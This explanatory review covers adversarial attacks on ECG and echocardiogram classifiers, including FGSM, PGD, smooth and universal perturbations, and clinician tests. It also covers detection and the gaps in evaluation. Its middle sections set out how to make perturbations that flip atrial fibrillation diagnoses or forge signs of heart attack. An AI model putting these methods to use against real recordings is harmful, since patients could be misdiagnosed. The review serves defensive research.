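# Adversarial attacks on ECG and echocardiogram classifiers, and how they can be detected

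## What do heart classifiers read, and what is an adversarial example?

An adversarial attack on a heart classifier is a small, deliberately chosen change to an electrocardiogram (ECG) or a heart ultrasound that makes a neural network give a wrong answer, although a clinician would still read the recording the same way. A neural network is a program that computes its answer from the input using many numerical weights learned from labelled examples. These networks now sort ECGs by heart rhythm and estimate from ultrasound video how well the heart pumps. Researchers first documented this vulnerability in networks that classify photographs. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, showed that networks that classify ECGs are vulnerable too.

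### The electrocardiogram as a list of voltages

An electrical wave passes through the heart muscle before each contraction, and electrodes on the skin pick up the voltage it produces. For each lead (a fixed pair or combination of electrodes), a model receives a list of voltages measured at evenly spaced instants. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (Wiedeman and Wang, 2024) describes the parts of a healthy beat. The P wave marks the electrical activation of the atria, the heart's upper chambers. The QRS complex marks the activation of the ventricles, the lower chambers that do most of the pumping, and the T wave marks their recovery. A standard clinical ECG has twelve leads, a portable Holter monitor has five to seven, and a smartwatch or hand-held recorder has only one.

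The most important rhythm disorder here is atrial fibrillation (AF), in which the atria fire without coordination. PhysioNet (2017), an online archive of physiological recordings, lists the signs of AF in its description of a public competition on detecting it. P waves disappear, small fibrillatory waves may replace them, and the RR interval, the time from one tall QRS spike to the next, becomes irregular. Because the spike is the largest feature of the trace, methods that time the beats tolerate a good deal of noise, but noise disproportionately affects methods that look for the P wave. Irregular timing alone is not enough to diagnose AF, because many other rhythms are also irregular.

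Both Han and colleagues and Wiedeman and Wang ran their attacks on recordings from that competition. Clifford, Liu and colleagues report in *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording* that it used 12,186 single-lead ECGs, 8,528 of them public, and that the task was to classify each recording as normal, AF, other rhythm, or too noisy to judge. Some of the correct labels are uncertain. The organisers picked out the 1,129 test recordings on which the leading algorithms disagreed most and had eight experts relabel them without seeing the earlier label. Agreement among the experts was 0.245 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. These were the hardest cases, so the figure is a poor guide to agreement on a typical trace, but it matters because the definition of an adversarial example depends on the label a human would give.

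Twelve-lead recordings contain much more data. The commonly used set, from a 2018 Chinese competition, holds 6,877 recordings from 11 hospitals with nine diagnostic labels, according to *RT-AFNet*, a paper on AF detection. It has 500 samples per second for each lead, compared with 300 in the single-lead set. A model therefore receives 30 seconds of ECG as 180,000 numbers from the twelve-lead set and 9,000 from the single-lead set.

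### The echocardiogram as video

An echocardiogram is an ultrasound of the heart. One study consists of dozens of video clips, still images and Doppler recordings (which measure the speed of blood or tissue), taken from more than a dozen standard angles called views. In the apical four-chamber view, for example, the probe sits near the tip of the heart and all four chambers are visible. Software has to identify the view before it can measure anything, so view classification is usually the first task. Madani, Arnaout and colleagues (2017), in *Fast and accurate classification of echocardiograms using deep learning*, trained a network on 15 views after shrinking each frame to 60 by 80 grey pixels. It labelled 91.7% of single images correctly, compared with 70.2% and 83.5% for two board-certified specialists who sorted samples of the same images.

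A second task is segmentation, or marking the pixels that belong to a given structure. *Echo-ODE* uses CAMUS for this task, a public dataset of two- and four-chamber sequences from 500 patients, with outlines of the left ventricle, its muscular wall and the left atrium.

The third task is estimating the ejection fraction (EF), the share of blood that the left ventricle expels in a beat:

EF = (largest volume − smallest volume) / largest volume

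European guidelines, summarised in *Investigating Deep Learning Models for Ejection Fraction Estimation from Echocardiography Videos* (2025), classify heart failure by ejection fraction (EF), calling an EF below 40% "reduced" and one of 40–49% "mildly reduced". If a ventricle holds 120 ml when full and 71 ml remain after the beat, the EF is 40.8%. If 73 ml remain, it is 39.2%, and the patient falls into a different class. Near a cut-off, an attacker therefore needs to shift the estimate only slightly to change the report. Ordinary model error can also change the class. The best of the five models compared in *EchoJEPA* (Munim, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2026) on a public set of adult videos missed the reference EF by 3.97 percentage points on average.

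Some EF models outline the ventricle and compute volumes from the outline. Others estimate EF directly from video, and *The segmentation ceiling* (2026) argues that adding an explicit outline does not improve them. Direct models can be harder to check, because they need not produce an outline that a clinician could compare with the image. Newer systems handle many tasks at once. *EchoDino* (2026), for example, tests one network on view classification, segmentation, EF and the detection of structural heart disease, among other tasks. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* reports that segmentation and EF are the most validated tasks, but warns of segmentation errors where the ultrasound has a poor path to the heart.

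### From sensor to report

Clifford and colleagues describe how one hand-held device records an ECG. A person holds an electrode in each hand for about 30 seconds. The device turns the voltage into a high-pitched 19 kHz sound, which a phone picks up through its microphone. Software on the phone recovers the signal and stores it in a file at 300 samples per second and 16 bits per sample, with a range of ±5 millivolts and frequencies between 0.5 and 40 Hz. A classifier reads the file and returns a probability for each of the four rhythms, and the most probable rhythm goes into the report. For an echocardiogram, the scanner writes a file in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. Software then strips out identifying text, cuts the video into frames and shrinks them before the model runs.

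A detector is a test that marks an input as suspect before anyone uses the classifier's answer. It would run between the file and the report, and might examine either the stored samples or the intermediate values that the classifier computes. In both cases, it would have only the result of what happened at the electrode, in the phone and in storage. How an outsider might gain access to those steps is a question of device and hospital security.

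### How an attack finds its perturbation

Here x is the recording, y is its correct label and θ is the model's weights. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the model is. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

Training adjusts θ to make the loss small, whereas an attack keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to make the loss large. To do this, the attacker needs the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives, for each sample, the rate at which the loss would rise if that sample's voltage increased slightly. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, so the model receives x + δ. The attack strength ε is the most that any single sample, or pixel, may change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial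 Attacks*, define the attacker's problem as finding the allowed δ that makes L(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, does this in a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x_adv is the altered recording, and "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0 where the entry is zero). Every sample with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. In the paper's best-known demonstration, ε was the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and this was enough to change the network's classification of a photograph.

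Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The subscript t counts the steps, x₀ is the original recording or a random point close to it, and α is the length of one step. "Clip" moves any sample that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better, and PGD has since become the standard test. Their images were handwritten digits and small photographs, so the result may not hold for ECG voltages.

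ε does not measure whether a cardiologist would notice a perturbation. It came from image research as a rough stand-in for "looks the same". On an ECG, a PGD perturbation leaves square-edged steps that no heart produces, so Han and colleagues smoothed their perturbations along the time axis.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear classifier, which multiplies each sample by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. For example, a linear classifier might score a 30-second recording of 9,000 samples for AF. Suppose each weight is either 0.0001 or −0.0001 per microvolt, and ε is 10 microvolts, a thousandth of the recorder's full range. These weights are invented for illustration.

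If each sample moves by 10 microvolts in the direction of its weight's sign, it adds 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001 to the score, and all 9,000 samples together add 9. If each sample instead moves 10 microvolts up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel. The average change in the score is then zero, and the typical change (the standard deviation) is √9,000 × 0.001, or about 0.095. Suppose the clean recording scores −4.5, which a logistic function (an S-shaped curve) converts to a 1.1% probability of AF. The random change leaves the probability at about 1%, while the change that follows the weights' signs raises the score to +4.5 and the probability to 98.9%.

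As the input gets longer, the aligned change grows in proportion to the number of samples, n, while the random change grows only in proportion to √n. The ratio between them therefore rises from about 95 to about 424 at 180,000 samples. However, a large input does not guarantee a successful attack. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, states that small adversarial perturbations of linear classifiers are possible where the score is small compared with the overall size of the weights.

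Real networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about how well the linear explanation applies to them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave linearly enough for it to apply, and offered the success of FGSM as evidence. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by tracing how networks respond along a line from a clean input. It found significant non-linearity even within a small perturbation, and more in the FGSM direction than in a random one. This is strong evidence against linearity as the full cause, although small changes to many input values can still add up. Wiedeman and Wang favour another explanation, that training data contain statistical patterns that are meaningless to people but correlate with the diagnosis, and training only for accuracy does not discourage a network from using them. This fits a remark by Han and colleagues that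 people read ECGs by coarse features, such as the RR interval and the shape of the P wave, which a small perturbation hardly alters.

### Noise, corruption and unfamiliar patients

In an adversarial example, the perturbation makes the model err, but a human would still give the recording its original label. Other things also make models err, and they will be far more common in the recordings a detector checks.

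Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on images of digits with random noise added. These networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Training with noise gave almost no protection, as expected from the linear arithmetic, because random noise is not designed to change a classifier's output.

Natural corruption is degradation that nobody designed, such as muscle noise or a loose electrode on an ECG. In ultrasound, it includes speckle, a grainy texture unrelated to anatomy; attenuation, which darkens deeper tissue because the signal weakens on its way down; and acoustic shadows cast by ribs. Munim and colleagues simulated shadows with a dark vertical band, and attenuation by multiplying each pixel's brightness by 1 − a·d, where d is the depth as a fraction of the image height and a is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. At the highest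 setting, the bottom edge kept 30% of its brightness. Under this heaviest attenuation, the average EF error rose from 4.87 to 5.91 points for EchoPrime, the most sensitive model, and from 3.97 to 4.17 for the largest of their own models. These changes to the image are plainly visible and raise the average error modestly. However, they are simulations, and an average can hide large errors in individual patients.

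A model can be less accurate on unaltered recordings when the patient population changes. Munim and colleagues fitted the final layers of their publicly released model to adult scans and applied it to children, whose hearts are smaller and differently proportioned. The EF error was 6.31 points, and it fell to 5.12 when they refitted those layers on children's scans. A detector that responds to anything unfamiliar could flag a child's scan as readily as an attack.

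The categories can overlap. Wiedeman and Wang point out that a change in recording conditions could by chance push a signal in an adversarial direction, and the model would then fail in the same way without an attacker.

### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker either submits inputs and sees only the outputs, or makes adversarial examples using a substitute model. Examples made for one model often fool another. This is called transfer, and Wiedeman and Wang attribute it to models learning the same fragile patterns when they train on the same task. Transfer makes keeping a model's weights secret a much weaker defence than it would otherwise be.

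Transferred attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks. The most resistant networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on small photographs kept 46% accuracy under white-box attack and 64% under black-box and transfer attacks. A result for a heart classifier therefore means little unless we know what kind of access the attacker had.

### Detectors, false alarms and AUC

A detector gives each recording a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. An alarm on an unaltered recording is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms, so a detection rate is meaningful only alongside the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

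A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of altered recordings a detector catches against the share of clean ones it flags, at every threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen altered recording scores as more suspect than a randomly chosen clean one. If two altered recordings score 0.9 and 0.6 and two clean ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the altered recording scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that would be unacceptable in a clinic, a detector can have a high AUC and still raise too many false alarms at the threshold a clinic would need to use.

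AUC also has a second use in this literature. Wiedeman and Wang train several networks for the same task and treat a case as uncertain when a score based on the networks' combined outputs passes a threshold, so that the case can be sent to a human. They report areas under different curves, such as one showing how the probability that the system is uncertain when it is wrong changes with the threshold. These areas measure how well the system's uncertainty tracks its errors, so they cannot be compared with a detector's AUC.

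## How small a change to an ECG can change the diagnosis?

For any one recording, this question has an exact form. *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning in Cardiology*, a review, defines the smallest perturbation that changes a model's answer as

δ* = the δ with the smallest size ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Here f(x) is the diagnosis the model gives to recording x, and ‖δ‖ is a measure of size, such as the largest change at any one sample. An attack can only give an upper bound on the smallest ‖δ‖ that changes the diagnosis. If it succeeds at strength ε, a perturbation no larger than ε is enough, but if it fails, a better attack might still succeed. Researchers often fix ε and report the share of recordings whose diagnosis they changed, so the share that could be changed at that ε may be higher. According to the review, few cardiovascular studies test their models under attack.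 Much of the detailed evidence on single-lead ECGs comes from two groups that both attacked networks trained on the PhysioNet recordings.

### A smooth perturbation

*Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2020) reported the better-known attack in *Nature Medicine*, a year after the preprint. The researchers used the 8,528 public recordings, which last from 9 seconds to about a minute. Of these, 5,076 were normal, 758 showed AF, 2,415 showed another rhythm and 279 were too noisy to judge. The researchers trained a 13-layer network on 90% of the recordings and tested it on the other 10%, where its accuracy was 0.88 on unaltered recordings. They then ran white-box attacks on it.

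Ordinary PGD is poorly suited to ECGs because it moves each sample separately, according to the sign of that sample's gradient. After many steps, a large share of the samples can end up at one of the two limits, +ε or −ε. Where neighbouring samples have opposite signs, the perturbation jumps by up to 2ε in 1/300 of a second, and the trace shows square steps.

A smooth adversarial perturbation (SAP) removes these steps by averaging over neighbouring samples. The attacker starts with a raw perturbation u and adds a smoothed version of it to the recording:

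x_adv = x + (1/m) · [(u ∗ K₁) + (u ∗ K₂) + … + (u ∗ Kₘ)]

Each K is a bell-shaped set of weights that add up to 1, and the m sets have different widths. Convolution, written ∗, replaces each sample of u with a weighted average of that sample and its neighbours. A wide K averages over many samples, and a very narrow one leaves u almost unchanged. Because the weights add up to 1, the smoothed perturbation stays within ε as long as u does.

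Suppose there is only one K, with weights ¼, ½ and ¼. If u alternates between +1 and −1, every average is zero and the perturbation vanishes. If u is +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1, the middle four values become 1, ½, −½ and −1, so the sudden drop becomes a slope. Smoothing a finished PGD perturbation would therefore destroy part of its effect. Han and colleagues instead ran PGD on u, with the averaging included in the gradient, to look for the u that raises the loss most after smoothing.

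The attacks were designed to make the network label atrial fibrillation (AF) as normal, because a missed AF diagnosis may increase a patient's risk of stroke and heart failure. For the other three classes, any wrong label counted as a success. The attacks changed the label of 74% of the test recordings that the network had first classified correctly. In one example, the network was 99% confident that a recording was normal before the attack and 100% confident that it showed AF afterwards.

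At least one press account misreports the main figure. Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) states that the network mistook normal tracings for AF in 74% of cases. The 74% covers every change of label across all four classes, including AF read as normal, so it does not give the separate rate for either of these errors.

### What clinicians saw

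Han and colleagues tested whether a human reader would still give the altered tracings the same diagnosis. They showed two clinicians, one of them a specialist in the heart's electrical system, 250 pairs of tracings, each an original and its altered version, and asked whether both belonged to the same class. On average, the clinicians said yes for 246.5 pairs and saw a different diagnosis in only 1.4%. This is good evidence that the attack did not change the rhythm, though comparing the two tracings side by side was easier than diagnosing the altered one alone.

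The same clinicians then tried to pick out the altered tracing in each pair. They were right 95% of the time on 100 pairs made by ordinary PGD and 62% of the time on 100 pairs made by the smooth method. Guessing would give 50%.

The preprint calls the smooth examples indistinguishable from real ECGs, which is too strong. The specialist in the heart's electrical system scored 65% and the other clinician 59%. Someone guessing on 100 pairs would score at least 65% about 0.2% of the time and at least 59% about 4% of the time, so at least one of the two could probably see some difference. In ordinary practice, a clinician has a single tracing, no clean copy to compare it with and no warning that anyone has altered it, so their success rate would probably be lower.

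### The neighbourhood of an adversarial example

Han and colleagues found that adversarial ECGs usually remained adversarial after small further changes, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to control every sample exactly. They added a little random noise to a finished perturbation, smoothed the result and clipped it back to the limit. They did this 1,000 times for one recording, and the network misclassified all 1,000 new versions. The procedure still produced adversarial examples for 87.6% of the test recordings that they had attacked successfully.

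The 1,000 versions form a band around the original trace when drawn on top of each other. The researchers joined the left part of one version to the right part of another where the two crossed, and the network misclassified these hybrids too. They also made 1,000 new traces by picking a random voltage within the band at each instant and smoothing the resulting curve. The network misclassified all of them.

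A whole region of altered signals therefore fools the network, so a list of known adversarial examples would be useless as a filter. But the experiment does not show that every smooth curve inside the band is adversarial. The last test mostly sampled the centre of the band, because averaging independent random values over neighbouring instants pulls them towards the middle. For the same reason, smoothing shrinks the noise added in the first test. Both tests show that the network still misclassifies the signal after small changes to a perturbation that already works, but a real recording chain may add larger changes.

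### How similar are two traces?

PGD and SAP both limit the largest change at any one sample. In *ECGadv*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020) argued that such limits suit ECGs badly. They took a list of numbers between −1 and 1, changed a few of them by 0.1, and drew the original and changed lists as grey pixels and as curves. The changes were much easier to see in the curves. People compare curves by their overall shape, so the total size of the changes is a poor guide to whether two traces look alike.

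One existing measure, dynamic time warping, stretches and compresses two curves in time to find their best match. Its rankings agree better with human judgement, but an attack needs a measure with a gradient, and the version that has one took 12.28 seconds of computing per step, compared with 0.05 seconds for simpler measures. Chen and colleagues therefore defined their own measure of smoothness:

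d_smooth(δ) = variance of (δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁)

The smoothness measure is the variance of the differences between consecutive samples of the perturbation. Suppose one perturbation adds 1 to every sample and another alternates between +1 and −1. The usual measure, the sum of the squared perturbation values, is the same for both. The smoothness measure is zero for the constant shift and about 4 for the alternating one. This matches what a reader would see, since a constant shift doesn't change the shape of the trace. A steady upward slope also scores zero, however large it is, so the measure has to be combined with some other restriction. Chen and colleagues kept the altered signal's mean at zero and its variance at one, and they also tested a version that added a small penalty for the perturbation's size.

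Their target was a 34-layer network for the same four classes, and they attacked only recordings that it had classified correctly. They chose the wrong diagnosis in advance, which is harder than causing any error at all. The attack minimised

D(x, x_adv) + c · g(x_adv)

where D is the chosen measure of difference, c sets the balance between the two terms, and g falls to zero once the target diagnosis has the highest score. With four classes there are twelve pairs of true and target diagnosis. With squared changes as D, success ranged from 95% to 100% across the pairs. With the smoothness measure it was 100% for eleven pairs and 99.72% for the twelfth, and with the combined measure it was 100% for all twelve. The attack turned AF into normal in 97.22% of cases with squared changes and in every case with the other two measures.

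These success rates look much worse for the classifier than the 74% of Han and colleagues, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Han and colleagues fixed a limit on the perturbation and counted successes within it. Chen and colleagues set no fixed limit in this experiment and let the perturbation grow until the attack worked, while keeping it as small as they could. Near-total success is unsurprising under those conditions, so the rate matters less than how the altered ECG looks.

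Two groups of people judged how closely altered ECG traces resembled the originals. One group was 57 people without medical training, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They saw an original trace with two altered versions and chose the closer one. In 81.34% of the trials, the majority chose the smoothness version over the squared-changes version, which had rows of small peaks that hardly ever occur in a heart rhythm.

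Three cardiologists then classified 48 shuffled traces, 12 of them original and 36 altered. All three gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original. Diagnosing each trace separately is a more realistic test than judging pairs, but this test was very small. Even if a cardiologist diagnosed 5% of altered traces differently from their originals, there would be about a one-in-six chance of seeing no differences in 36 traces.

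Most of the changes lay in the troughs of the trace, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the cardiologists judged the rhythm by the distance between peaks. The cardiologists thought that instrument noise might have caused the small changes. So a visible perturbation can still succeed if the reader has an innocent explanation for it.

### One perturbation for every patient

All the attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each recording. A universal perturbation is a single signal that an attacker can add to anyone's ECG. Chen and colleagues built perturbations from single recordings and added them to 100 others of the same class, with random shifts in time. For every pair of true and target diagnosis, the average success rate was above 97%. They had set a minimum size for the perturbations so that they would work on other recordings. When the perturbation covered only part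 of the 30-second recording, success usually fell sharply as the altered stretch became shorter. It fell less when the target was "other rhythm", a broad class that is easy to fall into.

Jia and Liao (2025), in *SCAR*, a December preprint, looked for one perturbation v that works across all diagnoses on twelve-lead ECGs. It maximises the average loss over the whole dataset:

choose v to maximise the average of L(θ, x + v, y) over all recordings x

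The researchers state that a limit of about 10 microvolts, which they treat as the usual one for invisible perturbations, is too small for a single perturbation to work across many patients, because heartbeats differ so much between people. This is plausible, since the same perturbation must push thousands of different waveforms in a harmful direction. But their published tests do not show where the threshold lies. They varied the limit from 20 to 600 microvolts on five chest leads and held it at 100 microvolts on the other seven, so no test came close to 10 microvolts on all leads.

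For the main experiment, they allowed changes of up to 200 microvolts on those five chest leads and 100 on the rest, or two small squares and one on standard ECG paper. They also restricted the perturbation to slow, smooth changes during optimisation. For comparison, they built a universal perturbation by an older method with the same limits and smoothed it afterwards. The table gives the share of recordings whose diagnosis changed. PTB-XL, CPSC2018 and Chapman-Shaoxing are public collections of twelve-lead ECGs.

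| Model and data | Older method, smoothed afterwards | SCAR |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, PTB-XL (the model used to build the perturbation) | 80.27% | 82.46% |
| ResNet, PTB-XL | 16.60% | 58.09% |
| Convolution and transformer hybrid, PTB-XL | 34.78% | 30.95% |
| Convolutional network, CPSC2018 | 25.26% | 29.20% |
| Convolutional network, Chapman-Shaoxing | 31.12% | 35.38% |

SCAR is barely better than the older method on the model used to build the perturbation. It is much better only on the ResNet, a network with shortcut connections between layers, and slightly worse on the hybrid. About a third of diagnoses changed on data from other collections. Perturbations built on Chapman-Shaoxing transferred even less well, changing only 8.41% of diagnoses on CPSC2018. Jia and Liao attribute this to noise in the Chapman-Shaoxing recordings, which they think forces a network to rely on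 coarser features. They did not test this by adding noise to a cleaner collection.

The preprint also does not explain a discrepancy in its main result. At a limit of 200 microvolts, the success rate is above 90% in the test of different limits but 82.46% in the table for the source model.

### When the altered trace imitates disease

Jia and Liao did not choose a target diagnosis for SCAR, but 90.2% of its successful attacks produced the same wrong diagnosis, myocardial infarction (a heart attack). They say the perturbation raises the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave. A raised ST segment is a classic sign of infarction. They describe the change as visible and as a way to deceive a cardiologist who would dismiss ordinary adversarial noise as an artefact.

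If that description is right, many of these recordings are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. Wiedeman and Wang define an adversarial attack as a small perturbation that leaves the "semantic content" of the input unchanged, and SCAR's stated aim is to rewrite that content. A cardiologist who sees a convincing ST elevation and suspects an infarction has read the trace correctly, and the network's infarction label also fits the trace. But the trace misrepresents the patient's heart, as a recording swapped with another patient's would.

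When judging a classifier, it is important to distinguish an error that no competent reader would make from agreement with a skilfully forged ECG. The error is a defect in the network, but the forgery succeeds because the data was poorly protected, and making the network read ECGs more like a cardiologist would not fix that. Someone who cares only about the harm has little reason to separate the two cases. In both, the patient has not had a heart attack, the original recording's label is still correct, and the patient could receive the same unnecessary treatment.

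It is also unclear how often SCAR produces a convincing forgery. According to Jia and Liao, cardiologists confirmed that changes below 200 microvolts in the chest leads look like plausible disease. The preprint does not report how many cardiologists took part, how many traces they saw or what share they accepted. The method also gives reason for doubt, because the perturbation is one fixed signal, heartbeats fall at different moments in different recordings, and the preprint describes no step that aligns them. A bump that lands on the ST segment in one patient should land on the P wave or the QRS complex in another. The preprint's enlarged view of a convincing case does not show how common such cases are.

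A reading test like the one in ECGadv would show whether SCAR's altered traces are adversarial examples or forgeries. Cardiologists would diagnose shuffled original and altered traces without knowing which was which. Altered traces that they still gave the original diagnosis would count as adversarial examples, and those they read as infarction would count as forgeries. Until someone runs this test, SCAR's 82.46% should not be compared directly with the 74% from Han and colleagues.

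### Which frequencies matter most

Any signal is a sum of waves of different frequencies, so researchers can confine a perturbation to one range of frequencies and measure how much it affects a classifier. Tiwari did this in *Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models*, a 2026 master's thesis at the University of Texas at Arlington, for networks that read ECGs from the MIT-BIH arrhythmia collection and networks that detect epileptic seizures in brain recordings. The tests included FGSM, PGD, attacks restricted to chosen frequency bands, and attacks that learned which frequencies to alter.

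Changes between 0 and 5 Hz reduced performance most steeply in both the ECG networks and the networks for brain signals. In the ECG networks, protecting the band from 5 to 20 Hz, where Tiwari places the QRS complex, also improved robustness significantly. The networks for brain signals remained highly sensitive to low-frequency changes even under strict limits on frequency. Rare classes were more vulnerable than common ones, which is a concern for medicine because they may include the arrhythmias that screening is meant to find.

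The effectiveness of slow changes is consistent with the success of SAP and SCAR, which both suppress fast changes. A resting heart beats about once a second, and the P and T waves are gentle curves, so a slow perturbation overlaps in frequency with much of the diagnostic information. Jia and Liao report that they could make SCAR's perturbation visually indistinguishable by confining it to still lower frequencies, but they give no success rate for that version. Any ranking of frequency bands also depends on how the researcher sets the attack strength in each band. Giving every band the same peak voltage may produce a different ranking than giving every band the same energy.

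Researchers disagree about which frequencies make a perturbation visible. Standard attacks leave square steps in the signal. Each step has a sharp edge, made of high frequencies, and a flat stretch at the wrong level, made largely of low ones. Han and colleagues' method, SAP, rounds off the edge by removing fast changes. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* (2025), which deals with time series in general, recommends removing slow changes instead. Its method reduces the shift in level and confines the perturbation to a short part of the signal. For ECGs, a test with clinicians supports SAP. Slow baseline drift is also a familiar flaw in real recordings, so a cardiologist may see it without becoming suspicious.

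### Twelve leads and other models

SAP also works on twelve-lead ECGs. In *CPR*, a second paper by the same pair, Jia and Liao (2025) used it to attack an 18-layer ResNet trained on PTB-XL, as the baseline for a defence. The attack lowered the network's F1 score from 0.796 to 0.532. F1 combines the share of true cases that a model detects with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The network's AUC, which measures how well it separates recordings with and without a diagnosis, fell from 0.919 to 0.687, still above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

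They also ran the network, without retraining it, on recordings from Chapman-Shaoxing, where SAP lowered its F1 score from 0.546 to 0.392. Even without an attack, switching to this unfamiliar collection lowered the score about as much as attacking the network on familiar data did. Some of that loss may come from differences in how the two collections define their diagnoses.

None of these studies shows whether twelve-lead networks are easier to fool than single-lead ones. The linear argument suggests they should be, because an attacker can change many more samples. A fair test would apply the same attack, with the same limit in microvolts, to one-lead and twelve-lead versions of the same network trained on the same patients.

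Missing units make the existing papers almost impossible to compare. Han and colleagues give their limit without a unit. *SCAR* cites the published version of that work for a limit of 10 microvolts, which is reasonable if the network received the stored voltages in microvolts, but this is not stated in the preprint. *CPR* plots attack strength from 0 to 0.10, again without a unit. Many programs divide each recording by its own standard deviation before the network reads it. A limit of 0.10 would then mean 15 microvolts for a trace with a standard deviation of 150 microvolts, and 30 microvolts for a trace with a standard deviation of 300. Chen and colleagues set no fixed limit in their main experiment and report no voltages.

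Only SCAR gives its limits in physical units. If its 10-microvolt reference is right, its universal perturbation may be 10 to 20 times larger at each sample than an invisible one made for a single recording. The larger size allows the attack to work without knowing the patient's ECG in advance.

The evidence that some types of network resist attacks better than others is also weak. In SCAR's table the hybrid network resisted better than the ResNet, but both faced a perturbation built for a third network, so the result measures how far their weaknesses overlap with that network's. An attacker who built a perturbation for the hybrid itself might do far better. Jia and Liao report that a standard network had only 4.1% robustness against ordinary PGD. White-box attacks have also succeeded against the 13-layer network of Han and colleagues and the 34-layer network in ECGadv. *Adversarial Evasion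 Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models* reports black-box attacks on a rhythm classifier.

The size of the change needed may depend more on how close a patient's ECG is to the boundary between two diagnoses than on the type of network. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025), a study of children with congenital heart disease, picks out "borderline" ECGs near that boundary and builds adversarial versions of them for training. A single success rate for a whole test set hides these differences between patients. The 26% of recordings that kept their label in Han and colleagues' test may be clear-cut cases, or the attack may have stopped too early. Reporting the smallest successful change for each recording, in microvolts, would better show a hospital which of its patients are most exposed.

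The largest gap concerns ECG foundation models, which learn general features from very many recordings before developers adapt them to particular diagnoses. Recent benchmarks concentrate on qualities other than resistance to deliberate perturbations. *BenchECG and xECG* (2025) compares these models on generalisation, range of tasks and quality of internal representations. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026) adds an analysis of those representations to the usual performance scores, including when there is little training data. Neither lists resistance to deliberate perturbations among its aims.

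Security researchers have begun to examine these models, but for privacy risks rather than misdiagnosis. *Inversion from ECG Foundation Model* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can reconstruct a patient's ECG from the embedding, the compact list of numbers that a cloud-based model returns, and infer sensitive clinical facts from it. A foundation model's features might be harder to disturb because they come from more varied data. But if many diagnostic tools use the same features, a perturbation that disturbs them could cause misdiagnoses in all of those tools at once.

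## Can an echocardiogram model be misled in the same way?

An echocardiogram model can probably be misled in the same way, but nobody seems to have shown it. Published adversarial attacks on these models are rare, if any exist, whether on view classifiers, EF models or newer systems trained on videos and written reports together. The evidence for a weakness is indirect and comes from the ECG results, attacks on models for ultrasound of other organs, and tests in which researchers degraded heart images without designing the changes to mislead a model.

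This gap is consistent with a wider pattern. *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning in Cardiology* reviewed 79 papers published between 2017 and mid-2025 and found a general lack of adversarial testing. Papers that did test robustness mostly added noise or made small geometric changes. The gap is more striking because the review's search required a term such as "robustness" or "fairness", which should have favoured papers that look beyond accuracy. But the review's conclusion is a qualitative judgement rather than a count, and it covers all of cardiology without a separate figure for ultrasound.

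Work on the reliability of echocardiogram models looks at errors in general, not only those caused by attacks. For example, Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI*, used 4,010 four-chamber videos to study whether a network's internal features can identify scans that an ejection fraction model is likely to misread for any reason.

An attack faces no obvious technical obstacle. For a network that outlines a structure, the attacker replaces the diagnosis in the FGSM formula with the correct outline, as *TMS-Net* (2022) does for cardiac image segmentation. This method applies to any kind of scan, so it isn't evidence about ultrasound in particular. For a model that estimates EF directly from video, the attacker can use the gradient of the estimate to raise it and hide a weak heart, or to lower it and make a healthy heart look weak. An attacker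 would also have materials to work with, since Munim and colleagues have released one of their models and a public collection holds 10,030 videos with measured EFs.

### An attack on thyroid ultrasound

The nearest direct evidence comes from the neck. Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, attacked a network that outlines nodules, or lumps, in the thyroid gland. They trained it on clips from one hospital and tested it on 31 nodules from other patients. They scored each outline against a radiologist's with the Dice coefficient:

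Dice = 2 × (pixels inside both outlines) / (pixels inside the first + pixels inside the second)

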